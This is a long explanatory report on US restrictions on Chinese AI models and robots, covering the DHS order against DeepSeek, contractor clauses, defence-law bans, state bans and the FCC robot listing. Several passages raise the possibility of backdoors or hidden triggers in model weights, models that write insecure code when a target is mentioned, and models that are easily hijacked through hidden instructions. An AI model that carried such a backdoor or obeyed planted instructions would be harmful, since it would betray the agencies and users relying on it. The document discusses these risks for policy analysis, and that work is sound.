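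In robots, a software flaw can lead to a model backdoor. Laflamme points out that an intruder who takes over a G1 could replace its onboard AI models or plant backdoors in them. Replacing the G1's Chinese models with American ones would not prevent this, because the intruder gets in through the robot's software. An American-built robot could also run a Chinese open-weight model without any of Unitree's firmware, and its maker would still have to worry about a backdoor in the weights.

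## The 2026 order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and told them to remove any they already had. The order also covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models, apparently even if those products run entirely in the United States. Yet nearly all of DHS's stated reasons are about data reaching China. Its only claim about the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

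DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude a supplier because of the risk it poses, without proof that it has harmed anyone. An order under the Act is called a FASCSA order.

### How the 2018 Act works

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) traces the Act to the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. Congress wanted a regular procedure for such cases and created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to run it. A senior official from the White House Office of Management and Budget chairs the council. The other members come from Homeland Security, Defense, Justice, Commerce, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the council's final rule on GovInfo.

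A case can start with a tip from inside or outside the government. The council then reviews public and secret information about the supplier, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). It looks for a supply chain risk, which Congress defined as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to spy on its users or disrupt their work. A model backdoor would be an unwanted function. Because the definition says "may", the council can act on a supplier's opportunity to do harm.

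If the council decides to recommend an order, it must notify the supplier, explain the criteria it used and share as much of its information as secrecy allows. The supplier has 30 days to argue against the recommendation.

One of three officials must issue the order, because the council cannot. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and systems that hold sensitive compartmented information (intelligence under especially tight access rules). Each can order agencies to stop buying a product (exclusion), take it out of their systems (removal), or both. A supplier barred from civilian agencies can therefore keep selling to the military, at least until another official acts.

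A supplier that loses has 60 days after learning of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. Winning is difficult, partly because the government can show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees. The court also read the Act broadly when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, an American company, from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. A challenge by DeepSeek would probably fail too.

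### The Acronis precedent

The government first used the Act to exclude a supplier in 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence issued an order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The order bars Acronis from intelligence agencies' purchases and requires its products to be removed from their systems. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) notes that the order took effect on July 11, 2025, has no end date, and did not appear on SAM.gov until September 18. SAM.gov is the federal contracting website where agencies list excluded suppliers.

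The public never learned what Acronis was supposed to have done. Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* quotes an entry that refers readers to the notice Acronis received and to an announcement on JWICS, a top-secret government network. The entry does not show whether the council had found wrongdoing by Acronis or objected only to its connections.

DHS was more open about DeepSeek and published a summary of its reasons. But its order could also reach much further. The SAM.gov entry in Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* (2025) orders the removal of products "provided by Acronis", and a company like Acronis knows who its customers are. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model weights, so a vendor can build on them without dealing with DeepSeek, and neither DeepSeek nor DHS has a list of those vendors.

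### What the order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, whose cover lists July 24, 2026 as the original release date. DHS filed a notice about the order with the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 19, and the notice appeared the next day. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out the delay, which is longer than the 69 days between the Acronis order's effective date and its appearance on SAM.gov.

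Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order's text. Civilian agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces for government buyers. They must also remove from their systems any products made by DeepSeek or its affiliates, as well as "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

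The order exempts national security systems and compartmented intelligence systems, even when a civilian agency runs them, because the Act puts other officials in charge of them. It does not apply to private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order names only one Chinese developer, so an agency could comply by replacing a DeepSeek model with one from Alibaba or Moonshot, although other rules might prohibit that.

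In Booz Allen's tests, mentioning the U.S. government barely affected DeepSeek V4-Pro's code but made the code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder much less secure. Those figures are shaky, but if they are right, an agency that followed only this order would remove DeepSeek's model and could keep using Qwen3-Coder, the riskier of the two.

Agencies must begin removing DeepSeek immediately unless they seek an exception, which they can do in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. A request needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to the agency's most important work, and should describe other ways to reduce the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, approves or rejects each request.

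DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. The natural starting point is the release date, July 24, which puts the deadline at September 22, four weeks before the public notice on October 20. That would be fair to an agency that received the order in July and knew what software it had, but much less fair to one that discovered a DeepSeek model in a vendor's product only after the vendor read about the order in October. Counting from the public notice would give such an agency until December 19.

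Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, log more activity, and add controls to keep data from leaving. These precautions are sensible for an app that contacts servers in China, but they would do little about a copy of DeepSeek's weights on an American server. A hidden trigger that made the model write bad code would produce no unusual traffic.

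### The reasons DHS gave

The order's summary of risks has the same mismatch. The table lists the main reasons and compares an agency whose staff use DeepSeek's own app with one that uses the same model on an American cloud.

| Reason in the order | DeepSeek's own app | Same weights on a U.S. cloud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Applies | Does not apply |
| Chinese law gives the state broad access to companies' infrastructure | Applies | DeepSeek holds none of the agency's data |
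| Creating an account hands over personal information and may let DeepSeek track users | Applies | Does not apply |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Does not apply |
| That data could yield intelligence on Americans or government programmes | Applies | Does not apply |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies | Does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies |

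*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes a passage in which DHS limits its point about personal information to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models". DHS did not limit the removal order in the same way.

The case for removing American-hosted copies therefore rests almost entirely on one sentence, which is qualified by the word "may". The reference to malware adds little, since an agency or cloud provider can scan the files for malicious code and load the weights with its own software. "Other security vulnerabilities" could mean a planted trigger, a tendency to write insecure code, or susceptibility to instructions hidden in emails. NIST's 2025 evaluation found evidence of the last of these in DeepSeek's older models, which were far easier to hijack than American ones.

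The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis of the app. The privacy policy is strong evidence for the concern about user data because DeepSeek wrote it. But neither the policy nor the app analysis can show what is in the model's weights.

There is still a practical argument for banning every copy. An agency can block DeepSeek's website, but it can't easily check where a vendor runs a model, and a vendor that uses an American cloud this month could switch to DeepSeek's cheaper API next month. A rule that allowed some copies would require agencies to keep checking. For an agency with good alternatives, a complete ban may be worthwhile even if the chance of a backdoor is very small. But this argument applies equally to the other Chinese developers, which DHS left out.

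### What contractors must do

Woollacott writes that the ban covers prime contractors and subcontractors as well as agencies. This is broadly right, but the ban applies to these companies through their contracts. Under the council's interim rule on GovInfo, an order requires private companies to remove a product from their own systems, or to stop buying it, only to the extent that the order applies to them as federal contractors or subcontractors.

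The usual mechanism is contract clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* summarises the clause as barring contractors from providing a banned product to the government or using one in performing the contract. The clause also requires contractors to check SAM.gov for new orders at least once every three months.

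A contractor that finds a relevant order must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used anything the order covers. This means searching the information it already has. It does not have to hire an auditor or reverse-engineer its suppliers' software.

If the contractor finds a banned product, it has three business days to tell the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, and then another ten to describe what it is doing about the problem. It must also put the same duties into its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software. So a software company three levels down from the agency may have to report a DeepSeek model to the company above it.

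Under the clause, the orders that apply to civilian agency contracts are those from DHS, so the DeepSeek order triggers these duties for a contractor whose contract includes the clause. But the clause tells contractors to check SAM.gov, which is separate from the Federal Register. The government can also write an order that is not on SAM.gov into a particular contract. A contractor that has read about the DeepSeek order in the news should therefore search SAM.gov and, if it finds nothing, ask the contracting officer. After the Acronis order, GSA notified some of its contractors directly, according to National Law Review.

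Newer contracts may contain the same duties under a different clause number. The government is rewriting the FAR, and in a notice on its version, DHS describes merging more than a dozen supply-chain provisions and clauses into four. The merged text keeps the requirements of the 2018 Act, so a contractor may still be barred from using DeepSeek even if "52.204-30" doesn't appear in its contract.

The hardest word to interpret in the clause is "use", and National Law Review criticizes the ban for leaving contractors to guess what it covers. A contractor's marketing staff are not performing a federal contract if they ask DeepSeek for slogans for a consumer product, but its programmers almost certainly are if they use a DeepSeek-based assistant to write software for the Treasury. A lot of ordinary office work falls between these cases, such as using an accounting tool that handles invoices for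 both federal and private customers.

### A help-desk tool built on DeepSeek

Suppose a small American company sells the Department of the Interior a help-desk tool that suggests fixes for computer problems employees describe. The company made the tool's model by training DeepSeek's weights further on old support conversations, and runs it in an American data centre. It has never paid DeepSeek or sent it any data.

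The department must remove the help-desk tool if the company developed it "using DeepSeek implementations". DHS apparently did not define this phrase, but it most likely covers the tool. In software, an implementation is normally a working version of something, which describes a running copy of DeepSeek's model well. DHS probably meant the phrase to cover more than services that DeepSeek itself runs, because it calls those "DeepSeek-hosted instances" elsewhere in the order. The company could still argue that DHS meant only those services.

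Small changes to the example make the answer less certain.

| What the vendor did | Does the order cover the product? |
|---|---|
| Sends employees' questions to DeepSeek's API | Yes |
| Runs DeepSeek's weights, altered or not, on a U.S. cloud | Very probably |
| Runs one of the small Llama-based models that DeepSeek released | Very probably, since DeepSeek made the model |
| Trained an American model on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear |
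| Wrote some of the tool's code with DeepSeek's help, but uses an American model | Unclear; a literal reading says yes |
| Runs a Qwen or Kimi model | No, unless its maker also used DeepSeek |

The order's wording could cover even a vendor that used DeepSeek only to write code. Woollacott describes the ban as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, a single function written by DeepSeek could make a large program illegal for a civilian agency to keep, even if the program contains no AI. The agency would have no way to find the function, and the vendor might not remember it. The security argument for this reading is that a model could have put a flaw in the code, but reviewing the code would address that risk more directly than tracing whether DeepSeek helped write it.

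It is harder to tell whether the order covers American models trained on DeepSeek's answers. These models contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but distillation can pass on behaviours, including some bad ones. DHS would have a reason to include them if it wanted to keep out hidden behaviour, but not if it mainly wanted to keep data out of China. The order's stated reasons suggest leaving them out, while its wording suggests including them.

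If the help-desk company's contract has the FAR clause and the company finds the order on a Monday, it should start its inquiry right away and has until Thursday to report. The inquiry is short because the company already knows which model it uses. The department must then remove the tool or seek an exception from CISA. The company cannot apply for the exception itself.

The obvious solution is to replace the model, which might take days if the tool only drafts answers. It could take months if other parts of the tool depend on the model's exact behaviour, as DoorDash expected for one of its own systems. The department might have to turn the tool off in the meantime, and by one way of counting, its deadline for requesting an exception passed in September.

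If the company bought the model instead of training it, and the supplier calls it "SupportBrain" without mentioning DeepSeek, the company could search its records and find nothing to report. It would have complied with the clause, but the department would still have a DeepSeek model on its network. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies third-party products as a major tracking problem. Agencies could reduce it by requiring every software vendor to name the base models in its products and to get the same disclosure from its own suppliers.

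A vendor that replaces DeepSeek to satisfy DHS should also check that the new model meets any AI terms in its GSA contract. GSA, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued its own AI policy on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Its contracting officers can use the policy immediately, before GSA has completed a formal rule.

### Beijing's reply and other objections

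Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights. This general complaint did not address any of the reasons in the order. The headline of the Associated Press story, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), attributes the reply to DeepSeek, but the story reports that DeepSeek had not responded to a request for comment.

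Mao's complaint about the app is weak. Few governments would want their officials typing work documents into a service hosted in a rival country, and China would surely object to its officials doing the same with an American chatbot. The complaint is more reasonable about a help-desk model in an American data centre, since DHS gave so little reason to think that model dangerous.

The order includes a summary of risks, but DHS has not published the evidence behind it. The notice refers to the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", and the public has seen neither. Some critics objected that DHS had not explained its decision. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which relays a BBC report, goes too far in saying that the department did not specify the threats behind it.

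DHS probably had the same kind of evidence about the weights as everyone else, and acted because the data concern was enough. It said publicly that the models "may" contain malware, and it could have used a stronger word without revealing its methods. The order also doesn't stop banks, hospitals and power companies from using the same weights, and a government that knew of a working backdoor would have a strong reason to warn them. The secret evidence could still include something alarming about the weights, because the government has good reasons not to reveal how it found a backdoor, if it found one.

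Civilian agencies were probably making little official use of the DeepSeek app by the time Mullin's order came out. NASA blocked DeepSeek on its systems in January 2025, and bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff that March to keep it off government devices. Use inside vendors' products is much harder to estimate, because agencies often do not know which models their vendors have chosen. Any large practical effect of the order will probably come from vendors checking their own products, and from some dropping DeepSeek for all their customers because that is simpler than maintaining a separate version for the government.

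## Rules for the military, intelligence agencies and states

The Navy banned DeepSeek on January 24, 2025, eighteen months before the release date on the DHS order. Congress later barred DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, and several states banned its app from government devices. Most of these rules restrict other Chinese developers much less. The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company, for example, but that listing alone probably doesn't stop a defence contractor from using Alibaba's free Qwen models.

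### The first bans, in early 2025

The Navy's ban was the broadest of the early ones. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a memo told service members not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", for work or personal tasks, because of concerns about their "origin and usage". It also told them not to download the model. A sailor who ran the model at home on an offline computer would therefore break the rule, even though no data could reach China.

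The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking DeepSeek on January 28, after reports that Defense Department employees had used it on government devices for about two days. The block stops people on those networks from reaching DeepSeek's app and website, but it doesn't affect vendors' products that run DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud, because those products don't connect to DeepSeek's servers.

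Outside the military, most early bans applied to devices. The House of Representatives told its staff not to install DeepSeek on House phones, computers and tablets or use it for official work. The House warned in its notice that "threat actors" were using DeepSeek to spread malware, a concern about criminals rather than DeepSeek's own intentions. The Commerce Department bureaus that acted in March also limited their instructions to government devices. NASA went a little further by prohibiting staff from using DeepSeek with the agency's data, so a NASA engineer could not paste a work document into the app on a personal phone.

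### The DeepSeek ban in the December 2025 defence law

Congress sets military policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act, which it often also uses to ban foreign technology. LawAI, a legal research organisation, compares the DeepSeek ban to the provision in the fiscal 2019 act that shut Huawei and ZTE out of government purchasing. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) became law on December 18, 2025, and one of its divisions is that year's intelligence authorization.

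The main provision is section 1532, which requires the Secretary of Defense to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the definition in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The term covers any AI that DeepSeek developed and any "successor" to it. It also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from anyone High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any company in which High-Flyer directly or indirectly owns at least 20%.

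An indirect stake is one held through another company. If High-Flyer owned half of an investment fund and the fund owned 40% of a startup, High-Flyer's indirect stake would normally be

0.5 × 0.4 = 20%,

which is just enough to bring the startup's models under the ban. "Supports" could reach further still, perhaps to a university laboratory that had accepted free computing time from High-Flyer. Section 1532 does not define the word.

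The definition depends on who developed a model, not where it runs, so the ban clearly covers both DeepSeek's app and its weights on an American server. The DHS order covers those weights only through the vague phrase "DeepSeek implementations".

Derivative models are as hard to classify here as under the DHS order. If an American company trained DeepSeek's weights further and renamed the result, the Pentagon would probably treat it as DeepSeek's AI or a successor. The case for covering an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers is much weaker. The law firm Freshfields warns in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that the word "successor" raises "potentially complex questions" of this kind.

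Contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. A company that writes logistics software for the Army can't use DeepSeek on that software, but it can use it on a project for a supermarket chain. Section 1532 makes no exception for small contracts or ordinary commercial products. It doesn't mention subcontractors, but Freshfields expects that they will have to certify that they comply. A company that certifies this falsely could be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that defraud it.

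The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis that national security requires, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations, and for "mission critical functions". Without the testing waiver, the Pentagon could not lawfully run DeepSeek's weights on its own systems to look for a backdoor. The "mission critical" waiver is the loosest, since most offices can describe some of their work as critical. The Secretary must reduce the risks of each waiver but can choose how.

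Another part of the same law addresses tampering more directly by ordering the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI that cover data poisoning, "adversarial tampering" and continuous monitoring. The Pentagon must add these standards to its existing cybersecurity rules for contractors. According to Freshfields, the standards apply to the AI systems the department uses, not only foreign ones. That makes sense, because an outsider can poison an American model's training data too.

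### Other Chinese developers under the same law

For Chinese developers outside the High-Flyer family, section 1532 only requires the Secretary to *consider* a ban. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that produces or provides AI models or applications and meets any of these conditions:

- It is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's Section 1260H list.
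- It has its legal home in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries owns, controls or influences it, and nothing has been done to reduce the risk.

Alibaba qualifies because it is on the Section 1260H list. Zhipu qualifies because the Entity List is part of the Consolidated Screening List, and Moonshot probably qualifies because it is based in Beijing. If the Secretary decides that such a company's AI threatens national security and issues guidance against it, contractors must stop using that AI on Pentagon work. Until then, section 1532 lets them use Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi.

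Several summaries of the law misstate the scope of the mandatory ban. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe a ban on AI from all four countries. Freshfields lists the conditions for a covered company as if they were part of the definition of covered AI. The statute defines these terms separately, and the mandatory ban uses only the definition about DeepSeek and High-Flyer. A contractor that relied on one of these summaries might drop Qwen when the law did not require it to, though doing so may be sensible if the contractor expects a wider ban.

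The deadlines for removing DeepSeek and for considering wider guidance both fell on January 17, 2026, and the contractor ban on DeepSeek took effect by that date. Section 1532 does not require the Secretary to announce a decision about the other companies, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published guidance against any of them. A contractor that wants to use Kimi on a Pentagon project should therefore ask its contracting officer before starting.

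Early in 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, critics objected that the government was treating a leading American developer more harshly than DeepSeek, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* reported. DeepSeek had no such designation, though the Navy and the Pentagon had already barred it by other means. Still, a supply-chain designation puts more pressure on contractors to cut all ties with a company.

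### A narrower rule for intelligence agencies

Section 6604 of the same law orders the Director of National Intelligence to write standards that require agencies to remove DeepSeek from their national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. The standards were due within 60 days, by February 16, 2026, and must include exceptions for research and national security, with precautions for each.

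Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, but section 6604 covers only "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", according to AGORA's copy of the text. An analyst who loaded DeepSeek's weights into an American program might not count as using the application. This limit is odd because the most secret government networks are not connected to the public internet. The DeepSeek app could not reach its servers from such a network, but a copy of the weights would work there, and so would any backdoor in them.

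In practice, the gap is narrower because section 1532 also applies to the NSA and several other intelligence agencies that belong to the Defense Department. The CIA is outside the department, but the Director of National Intelligence could write standards stricter than the law requires.

### The Section 1260H list

Section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. A company can qualify through links to the Chinese armed forces or by contributing to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the list grew from 134 companies to 188 on June 8, 2026. The additions included Alibaba, the robot maker Unitree, and Baidu, a search company that also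 develops AI models.

The Pentagon lists companies for their connections, not for flaws in their products, so Alibaba's listing is not evidence that anyone found a flaw in Qwen, and Unitree's is not a ruling on the tunnel in the Go1. Alibaba denied that it works for the Chinese military or takes part in military-civil fusion, and it threatened legal action. Baidu called its designation "entirely baseless".

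For most of the list's history, a listing mainly hurt a company's reputation. It does not stop American businesses from trading with the company or impose export controls. But the fiscal 2024 defence act added two contracting bans. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies. From June 2027, it also may not buy their products or services through third parties. A later law extends the restrictions to parent companies and subsidiaries linked to a listed company by a majority stake, which should include Alibaba's cloud business.

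The bans that Tech Times describes limit what the Pentagon itself may buy. Tech Times also warns that an American contractor risked losing Pentagon work if it still had any contract with a listed company after June 30, which goes further than those bans. For example, a contractor could sell aircraft parts to the Air Force and rent Alibaba's servers for a shop in Singapore without supplying those servers to the Air Force. Michael Hirson of 22V Research predicts more cautiously in the same article that the 2027 ban "could force some U.S. firms" that work with the military to drop listed suppliers.

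### Whether free Qwen weights count as a purchase

The contracting bans suit goods that are bought and sold, but they are hard to apply to a free download. A Pentagon office that downloads Qwen's weights pays Alibaba nothing and signs no purchase contract. It does accept a licence, but it is a standard open-source one that gives everyone the same permission. The direct ban therefore almost certainly doesn't apply.

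The Pentagon, however, can't now sign a contract to pay Alibaba for access to Qwen through its API. If a contractor buys that access and passes the service on to the Pentagon, the 2027 ban should cover that too, since the Pentagon would be getting Alibaba's service indirectly.

It is unclear whether the bans would apply if an American vendor built Qwen's weights into a help-desk tool and sold the tool to the Army after June 2027. The Army would be paying for something that contains Alibaba's work, so a strict official could call it an indirect purchase of Alibaba's product. The vendor could answer that Alibaba sold nothing and earned nothing, and that the bans exist to keep Pentagon business away from listed companies. It could also argue that the model is only a component of the tool, since procurement law often treats components differently from finished products. The vendor probably has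 the better argument if the ban is meant to cut off revenue, but few companies would want to test it with an important customer.

A contractor could also write software with Qwen on its own computers and deliver only the finished code. The Pentagon would then receive no part of Qwen, so even the 2027 ban would be hard to apply. Yet Booz Allen's test of Qwen3-Coder suggested that this kind of use is risky.

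Guidance under section 1532 would be a much simpler way to keep Qwen out. It would apply based on who developed the model, so nobody would have to decide whether a free download is a purchase, and it would cover a contractor's programmers as well as the products they deliver. The Secretary could issue it without waiting for Congress.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence authorization bill on December 8, 2026, which then still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The committee had approved a Senate version in June, and the House had passed its own on July 22. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) identifies these earlier versions as S. 4784 and H.R. 8800.

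The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) doesn't mention Chinese AI models in any section heading of its procurement and research titles. The closest is section 234, which covers a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. This is only weak evidence that Congress has left the subject alone, because the 2025 DeepSeek provisions were in the cyber title and the intelligence division.

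The Senate committee's June summary of its version covers cyber and AI but lists no ban on Chinese models. It does list security standards for AI agents across the Defense Department. Good standards could reduce the risk of hijacking regardless of a model's country of origin. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that section 163 of the House version banned military use of Chinese humanoid robots, but the procurement title of the negotiated bill ends at section 155.

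The existing DeepSeek ban, Section 1532, doesn't depend on the new bill. It has no expiry date, so it stays in force unless Congress changes it.

### State bans

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices within two weeks of one another in early 2025. Their orders differ mainly in how many Chinese products they cover and how they treat contractors.

| State and date | Who is bound | Which models | Are contractors included? |
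|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, January 31 | Users of state-issued devices | AI apps affiliated with China, including DeepSeek | Only when they use state-issued devices |
| New York, February 10 | Users of state-managed devices and networks | DeepSeek's app | Only when they use state devices or networks |
| Virginia, February 11 | State agency staff, and anyone using state wireless networks | DeepSeek's app and any other app it develops | Yes, on state-owned or leased equipment |

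Texas bans the widest range of products, since its ban should also cover the Qwen and Kimi apps. Virginia's order is the most explicit about whom it covers. A visitor who opens DeepSeek on a personal phone while using the guest Wi-Fi in a state office breaks the order, but a contractor can use DeepSeek on its own laptop and network, even for state work. The federal rule for Pentagon contractors instead depends on what the work is for, regardless of who owns the computer.

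Virginia modelled its order on a 2022 ban on TikTok and WeChat. The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) gave staff one day to delete the app and allowed an exception for public safety. It cites the China Mobile code, the iPhone app's weak encryption and the database that Wiz found open, which are good reasons to keep an app off a state phone. It also cites a test by the technology company Cisco in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, but that mostly concerns what a malicious user could do with the model, not the safety of Virginia's data.

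None of the three orders clearly covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American vendor's own servers. Virginia's comes closest, but an app that an American company built around those weights would not ordinarily be described as "developed by DeepSeek." Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills in early 2025 that named DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models, but those bills also applied only to state-issued devices.

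## Restrictions on robots, and the models inside American ones

In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred most new models of mobile robot made abroad, including in China and Germany, from the American market. The rule depends on where a company builds a robot and what its parts cost, not on who trained the AI model that controls it. An American robot can therefore legally run on Chinese model weights, and some probably do, because NVIDIA has built models for robot makers on Alibaba's Qwen.

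### The FCC's robot listing

The security finding came from a group of officials from several agencies, convened by the White House, rather than from the FCC. On July 27, the group told the FCC that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A 2019 law on communications networks then required the FCC to put the robots on its Covered List. The FCC did so the next day, in a notice that also covers power inverters but treats the finding on them separately (FCC, 2026).

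Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the Covered List cannot get it, so the government can keep a robot out without finding a flaw in that particular robot. Every applicant must certify that its product is not on the list.

The FCC's definition covers a machine that moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a human operator, and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with its docking station. The machine must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation. Humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and heavier robot vacuum cleaners all meet the definition. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that in August the FCC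 told warehouse operators that vehicles following fixed paths may also meet it.

Cars, medical devices and robots fixed in one place are exempt, and drones have their own entry on the list. The exemption therefore covers a Chinese robot arm bolted to a factory floor, even if it has a camera and an internet connection, but not the same arm on a wheeled base.

"Foreign-produced" has a less obvious meaning. The FCC uses a test from the Buy American Act, a law about government purchasing. A robot counts as domestic only if its maker manufactures it in the United States and

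cost of American components ÷ cost of all components > 0.65.

The threshold rises to 0.75 in 2029. If a startup in Texas assembles a humanoid from $20,000 worth of parts, and $12,000 worth are American, the ratio is 0.6 and the FCC treats the robot as foreign. If the startup switched $1,500 worth of foreign motors to an American supplier at the same price, the ratio would rise to 0.675 and the robot would pass until 2029. Parts from allied countries get no credit, so Japanese gears lower the ratio as much as Chinese ones.

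A company whose robot fails the test can ask the Pentagon for a conditional approval. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the company must disclose its owners and suppliers and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, including how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. It must then report its progress every quarter. Applications close on January 1, 2028, and the Pentagon's decisions are final.

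### Why older robots stay on sale

The restriction only blocks new authorisations. According to a fact sheet the FCC (2026) published with the notice, shops can still import and sell models it has already approved, and owners can keep using theirs. This does not cover robots that were already in a warehouse on July 28 but had no authorisation.

The rule is therefore a poor remedy for known flaws. A Unitree robot with the Bluetooth flaw can stay on sale if it was already authorised, while a safer successor needs the Pentagon's approval before it can be authorised.

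Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers of covered equipment from using the usual simplified procedure for changing an approved device. According to Sidley, this would have blocked even security patches for the robots. On the day it listed them, the FCC waived the restriction until at least January 1, 2029, for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers. The waiver lets Chinese manufacturers repair their robots, but there is no easy way to allow this without also keeping open an update channel that a manufacturer under pressure from Beijing could misuse.

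Changes to a robot's hardware need separate permission. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports the first waiver allowing such changes to a robot. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* names Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories, as the beneficiary.

### The evidence behind the finding

The officials' stated concern is mostly about robots' network connections. They warn that attackers could use robots to watch Americans, collect data that would help foreign intelligence services, or "remotely commandeer the robots". A remote-access backdoor or an ordinary software flaw could create these dangers. In the passages the FCC quotes, the officials do not mention behaviour hidden in a model's weights.

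The officials could also cite a real incident. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes how someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. Sidley adds that the vulnerability exposed camera feeds and maps of the rooms. The incident is good evidence that a connected robot can be a serious privacy risk, but weaker evidence for a rule based on where the robot was made, because an American company can also leave a server badly protected.

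The officials also warned that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy. Security testing could not address this risk, because the American owner of a perfectly secure Chinese robot would still depend on a Chinese factory for spare parts.

### Bills on what the government buys

The FCC's fact sheet says that the listing does not affect sales to the federal government or the government's own use. Two proposals in Congress would cover both.

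Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the American Security Robotics Act on March 26, 2026, and Representative Elise Stefanik sponsored a companion bill in the House. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill, once enacted, would immediately bar federal agencies from buying ground robots made or assembled by a covered foreign entity. A year later, agencies would also have to stop operating these robots and spending federal money on them. The ban would extend to robots used under service contracts, so an agency could not hire a security firm to patrol with a Chinese robot dog. The bill includes some exemptions, including for security agencies.

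The bill has support from both parties but has made little visible progress. WTFVote's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the Senate version after it was referred to the Homeland Security committee on the day it was introduced. ModernAction's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House version went to the Oversight committee on April 2.

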